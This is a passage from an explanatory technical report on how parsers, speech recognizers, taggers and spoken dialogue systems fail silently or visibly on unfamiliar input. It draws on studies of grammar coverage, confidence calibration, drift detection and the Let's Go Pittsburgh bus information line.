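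Those 20 hours do not include work on the grammar. Its developers had greatly expanded the lexicon for the hiking project, and only 9% of the distinct words in the brochures were missing from it, compared with 43% of those in the Wikipedia articles. MacKinlay and colleagues do not say how long the expansion took. Adding a missing financial term requires only a new lexicon entry, but adding a missing construction requires a linguist who understands how hundreds of existing rules interact.

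Repairs to hand-written rules may also fail to carry over to the next domain, as happened when the name recognizer tuned to company filings was applied to business news. Developers need no such expertise to train MST and Malt, which work for any language that has a treebank in the right format. For a new domain, however, someone has to annotate full trees without a grammar to propose candidates.

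## Whether systems signalled their failures

Developers can fix an error, and users can allow for it, only if they know about it. Parsers differ greatly in how they respond to an unusual sentence such as "I'm out ta here", which Kummerfeld and colleagues found in an e-mail.

| Kind of parser | Output for "I'm out ta here" | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Strict hand-written grammar with no entry for "ta" | No analysis | The missing output |
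| Hand-written grammar that can fall back on fragments | "I'm out", "ta" and "here" as separate pieces | The break into pieces |
| Statistical parser | A full tree, with "ta" as a proper noun | None |

Kummerfeld and colleagues observed the statistical parser's mistake, while the other two outputs are what such grammars would typically return. A silent error is a wrong output with no sign of trouble.

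### How often grammars returned nothing

A grammar's coverage is the share of sentences for which it finds at least one analysis. In *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus*, Baldwin, Bender and colleagues (2004) measured the coverage of the English Resource Grammar (ERG) on 20,000 strings of words from British books, newspapers and other writing. Linguists had developed this version mainly on conversations about scheduling and e-mails about online shopping. A parse failed if the string contained any word missing from the lexicon, other than a name or number. The shares below are calculated from their results.

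| Outcome | Share of all strings (%) |
|---|---|
| A word was missing from the lexicon | 68 |
| All words known, but no analysis | 14 |
| One or more analyses, none of them correct | 3 |
| One or more analyses, including a correct one | 15 |

The grammar failed visibly on 82% of the strings. In 17% of the cases where it did return analyses, none was correct. That figure understates the silent errors, because the grammar found an average of 64 analyses for strings of 10 to 20 words, and a program that has to choose one may choose a wrong one.

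Both kinds of failure were less common in the domains the linguists had built the grammar for. There it usually covered more than 80% of new sentences, and at least 90% of the sentences it covered had a correct analysis. On the British texts, it covered only 57% even of strings whose words were all in the lexicon.

Baldwin and colleagues attributed 40% of the failures on those strings to gaps in the lexicon and 39% to missing constructions. Another 11% came from ungrammatical strings or lists of names and numbers, such as addresses, for which returning nothing was reasonable.

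One of the gaps was of a kind that can also cause silent errors. The lexicon might list "table" as a noun but not as a verb. If it also lists "can" as a verb meaning to put into cans, the grammar can still analyse "They can table motions", but with the meaning that they put table motions into cans. Nothing in the output shows that an entry was missing.

Builders could raise coverage by making a grammar less strict. Carroll and Briscoe's earlier grammar, discussed in *Apportioning Development Effort in a Probabilistic LR Parsing System Through Evaluation* (1996), relied on a lexicon of the objects and clauses each verb can take. Missing entries for verbs were its largest source of errors, and it covered an estimated 20% or so of general text. Their new grammar used only part-of-speech tags and punctuation. It covered 79% of a varied sample from the Brown Corpus, on which they had developed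 it, and 69% of transcribed British radio programmes that they had not used. When they restored the verb information for 250 sentences that the new grammar could parse, 31 no longer parsed.

The looser grammar allowed some 240 analyses for a Brown sentence of average length. Carroll and Briscoe therefore called coverage a weak measure, since finding at least one analysis was weak evidence that the parser had analysed the sentence correctly. They tested their statistical ranker on 250 sentences for which the grammar could produce the correct analysis. In about a third of them, the top-ranked analysis had at least one phrase boundary that conflicted with the correct analysis. Relaxing the grammar had replaced many visible failures with analyses, some of which were wrong with no sign of failure.

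### Falling back on fragments

*Parsing the Wall Street Journal using a Lexical-Functional Grammar and Discriminative Estimation Techniques* (Riezler, King and colleagues, 2002) describes a parser with a strict hand-written grammar and a second grammar for sentences the first could not parse. The second grammar divided a sentence into well-formed clauses and phrases, and treated any word that did not fit into one as a separate piece. If several divisions were possible, the parser chose the one with the fewest pieces. For the incomplete sentence "The golden share was scheduled to expire at the beginning of", it returned one clause and the leftover word "of". The parser also limited its work on sentences that took too much time or memory, which could leave them only partly analysed.

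With these additions, the parser produced some output for every sentence and recorded whether the analysis was full or partial. The F1 scores below measure how well it recovered grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject.

| Test text | Kind of analysis | Share of sentences (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ | Full | 74.7 | 82.5 |
| WSJ | Partial | 25.3 | 69.0 |
| Brown Corpus | Full | 79.6 | 77.9 |
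| Brown Corpus | Partial | 20.4 | 61.5 |

In both corpora, partial analyses scored much lower than full ones, so the "partial" label was a useful warning, but it missed many errors. Even if the ranker had always picked the best full analysis, F1 on WSJ would have been only 88.5, so some of the unflagged errors came from the rules, not the ranking.

The table does not show how the label behaves under domain shift, because Riezler and colleagues scored the two corpora by different schemes. Under a single scheme, the parser scored about the same on both, 73.0 on WSJ and 74.0 on Brown. Testing whether partial analyses become more common as accuracy falls would require a harder change of domain.

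### Confidence scores

Statistical systems nearly always return a complete output, but they also calculate probabilities that could serve as a warning. A speech recognizer can store its most promising word sequences in a lattice, a network in which each path is one possible transcript. Each path's score is the product P(X | W) × P(W) that the recognizer uses to choose its output. The confidence in a word is then

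P(word | sound) = sum of the scores of paths with that word at that point ÷ sum of the scores of all paths

This calculation uses the same models as recognition, so it can repeat their errors. In the earlier shipping forecast example, a recognizer with news counts scored "strong gains" 4.8 times as high as the correct "strong gales". If these are the only two paths, its confidence in the wrong word is 4.8 ÷ 5.8, or 83%.

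Because the model treats similar frames as independent evidence, its confidence is also too extreme. In the earlier example of ten such frames, its confidence in the wrong word is 99.9%, but it should be 67% if the frames amount to one piece of evidence. Reducing the weight of the acoustic scores makes the confidence less extreme, but does not help when a speaker says a word that is missing from the lexicon. The probabilities of the paths always add up to 1, so all of the probability then goes to wrong words.

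The same calculation works for a translation system's list of candidates. With the invented scores in the earlier medical example, the parliamentary system would give "of directors" a confidence of 0.008 ÷ 0.009, or 89%, although "of administration" was the correct translation.

### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, measured this in three steps:

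1. Sort the predictions by confidence and divide them into bins of equal size.
2. In each bin, compare the average confidence with the share of predictions that were correct.
3. Square the differences, average them over all the predictions, and take the square root.

Suppose that a tagger trained on news labels 300 words of news and 300 words of e-mail, with the same confidence scores in both.

| Bin of 100 words | Average confidence | Share correct, news | Share correct, e-mail |
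|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Highest confidence | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The calibration error is

- News: √[(0.02² + 0.01² + 0.01²) ÷ 3] = 0.014
- E-mail: √[(0.10² + 0.18² + 0.10²) ÷ 3] = 0.132

A developer who checked only the news might trust every tag in the top bin, expecting three errors per 100 words, but there would be 12 per 100 in e-mail. The scores would still help a person find mistakes, since half of the tags in the lowest bin are wrong. Calibration alone does not make scores useful in this way, because a tagger that gave every word the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, would be perfectly calibrated but no help in finding errors.

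Nguyen and O'Connor trained a hidden Markov tagger and a CRF on *Wall Street Journal* articles, limiting the CRF's training data so that both tagged about 88.7% of words correctly. The hidden Markov tagger tended to be very underconfident and the CRF overconfident, though the CRF had the smaller calibration error. Tags given 90% confidence could therefore be correct at quite different rates in the two taggers, despite their equal overall accuracy. The overall calibration errors probably understate what a user would see, because Nguyen and O'Connor pooled predictions for all 47 possible tags of each word, and most of those tags are easy to rule out.

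They also compared two classifiers that predicted whether a tweet had contained a smiley. Naive Bayes, which treats the words of a text as independent evidence, had a slightly higher F1 than logistic regression (73.8 against 72.9) but more than twice the calibration error (0.105 against 0.041). The Naive Bayes probabilities were too close to 0 and 1, as expected of a model that counts related evidence several times.

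None of these experiments covered parsers or compared calibration inside and outside the training domain. The taggers were trained and tested on the same newspaper, and the tweets came from the same service a year apart. Confidence is likely to become less reliable under domain shift, since it depends on the same counts as the output, but these results do not measure by how much.

### Detecting a change in the input

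A system in daily use could also look for changes across many inputs. In *We're not in Kansas anymore*, Dredze, Oates and Piatko (2010) observed that researchers had studied how to adapt systems far more than how to detect when they need adaptation. Their method needs no correct labels because it tracks a classifier's margins, which measure how far each input's score lies from the boundary between two answers.

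The method compares recent margins with earlier ones by the A-distance, which is closely related to the divergence in the theory of adaptation:

A-distance = 2 × the largest difference between the shares of old and new margins that fall in the same range

The maximum is over a chosen set of ranges. UMBC ebiquity's *Detecting Domain Shift* (2010), a summary of a talk on this research, gives the example of a film review classifier that also begins to receive book reviews. Suppose that 10% of the film reviews had a margin below 0.5, and that the share rises to 35% after the book reviews arrive. The distance is then at least 2 × (0.35 − 0.10) = 0.5, and the system could alert its developers once the distance passes a threshold.

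Dredze, Oates and Piatko reported that the method detected shifts effectively on a variety of datasets. A change such as British spelling alters word counts, but it alters margins only if the classifier relies on the affected words. However, margins can be as large for wrong answers as they were for right ones, in which case they don't reveal the failure. The method also needs enough inputs to distinguish a real change from chance, so it cannot detect a shift from the first unfamiliar sentence.

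### A bus information line

Telephone systems for the public had to act on confidence scores. A common design accepts an answer if confidence is high, asks the caller to confirm it if confidence is moderate, and repeats the question if confidence is low. Suppose that a confirmation adds one turn to the conversation and an unnoticed mistake adds five. Accepting an answer that is right with probability p then adds 5 × (1 − p) turns on average, which is less than one when p is above 0.8. If noise on the line means that answers with a score of 0.8 are right only 62% of the time, accepting them adds 1.9 turns on average, and the system should have asked the caller to confirm them.

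Let's Go, a telephone line that gave Pittsburgh bus times, asked callers to confirm each piece of information instead of relying on confidence. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University opened it to the public in March 2005, for the hours when no human operators were on duty. *Let's Go Public!* (Raux, Langner and colleagues, 2005) reports a WER of 68% in the first three weeks. In earlier controlled tests, the same recognition program and acoustic models had a WER of 17% for native speakers and 43% for non-native speakers.

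Some of the public recordings contained only background noise or remarks to someone else in the room, but the word error rate was still 60% when these were excluded. People called from the street, or from rooms with crying babies or a loud television. They also asked about routes and neighbourhoods that the system did not cover, often using words that were not in its vocabulary.

The difference may be due partly to the language model, not only to the callers and their surroundings. The researchers had redesigned the conversation for public use and had no recordings of answers to its new questions, so they trained the model on artificial sentences made from templates. That model probably differed from the one used in the controlled tests.

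Raux and colleagues distinguished non-understandings, in which the system extracted no meaning from the caller's words, from misunderstandings, in which it extracted the wrong meaning. Together they affected 55% of turns. A misunderstanding is a silent error until the system asks for confirmation and the caller says no. Confirming everything made conversations slow, and callers could get stuck on one question.

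Confirmation did not catch every failure. In *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System*, Raux, Bohus and colleagues (2006) counted a call as complete if the system had obtained enough information to look up a bus or to tell the caller that it did not cover the request. They listened to a sample of the recordings and judged only 79% of the complete calls successful.

### What recordings of real callers added

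Errors seemed to change how people spoke. In the 2005 recordings, 58% of the calls checked included over-articulated speech, and 31% of another sample included signs of frustration, such as sighs or swearing. In turns that followed a non-understanding, the system made more errors when the caller over-articulated, spoke loudly or sounded frustrated. Raux and colleagues pointed out that these ways of speaking might be a result of the errors, a cause, or both. If they are both, a recognizer's mistakes can produce speech even less like its training data. A benchmark of fixed recordings cannot show this effect, because the speakers never hear the system's replies.

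Benchmarks also usually supply speech already cut into utterances, while Let's Go had to detect when a caller started and stopped talking. In their 2006 study, Raux and colleagues examined 102 calls and found at least one turn-taking failure in 85% of them. In just over half of the calls, the system broke off its sentence because of a noise or an "uh-huh". Turn-taking problems, which WER does not count, were the main reason for about a fifth of the failed calls.

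Telling callers about a failure helped only if they knew what to do next. Many of the original messages began "Sorry, I didn't catch that", and callers often started talking before they heard the advice that followed. The researchers removed the apology, shortened the advice and added specific requests, such as to speak louder or use fewer words. After these changes, the system correctly understood the caller's next reply following 24.1% of non-understandings, up from 19.8%. The researchers compared only three days before the changes with three days after, so other differences between those days may have contributed.

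Experiments on a public system can be better controlled if different callers get different versions. In August and September 2005, the researchers compared three opening questions with about 1,000 calls each. The system failed to understand 53% of first replies when it asked "What can I do for you?", compared with 32% when it asked for a bus number or departure place. The share of calls completed did not differ significantly, perhaps because the system returned to the narrower question after two failures. Eskenazi, Black and colleagues' *Let's Go Lab* offered the line to other researchers for experiments, by which time it had answered more than 52,000 calls.

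Dialogue systems could represent their uncertainty by keeping several possible answers with a probability for each. In laboratory studies, this made them more robust to recognition errors. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use*, Williams tested the method with real callers on bus routes, stops, dates and times. To his surprise, it improved accuracy for two of the four and reduced it for the other two. The result suggests that probabilities which help in the laboratory can mislead a system in public use.

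These recordings could not show how much of the error came from domain shift. Raux and colleagues retrained their acoustic models on transcribed public calls, starting from the original models, but this barely reduced the WER on other calls. In the 1992 travel experiments, by contrast, training on spontaneous instead of read requests had removed a third of the errors. The Let's Go researchers suspected that their models were too simple to benefit, and planned to train a recognizer entirely on public calls. Without that comparison, they could not rule out that much of the 68% came from noise and unclear speech that no recognizer of the time could have handled, whatever its training data.
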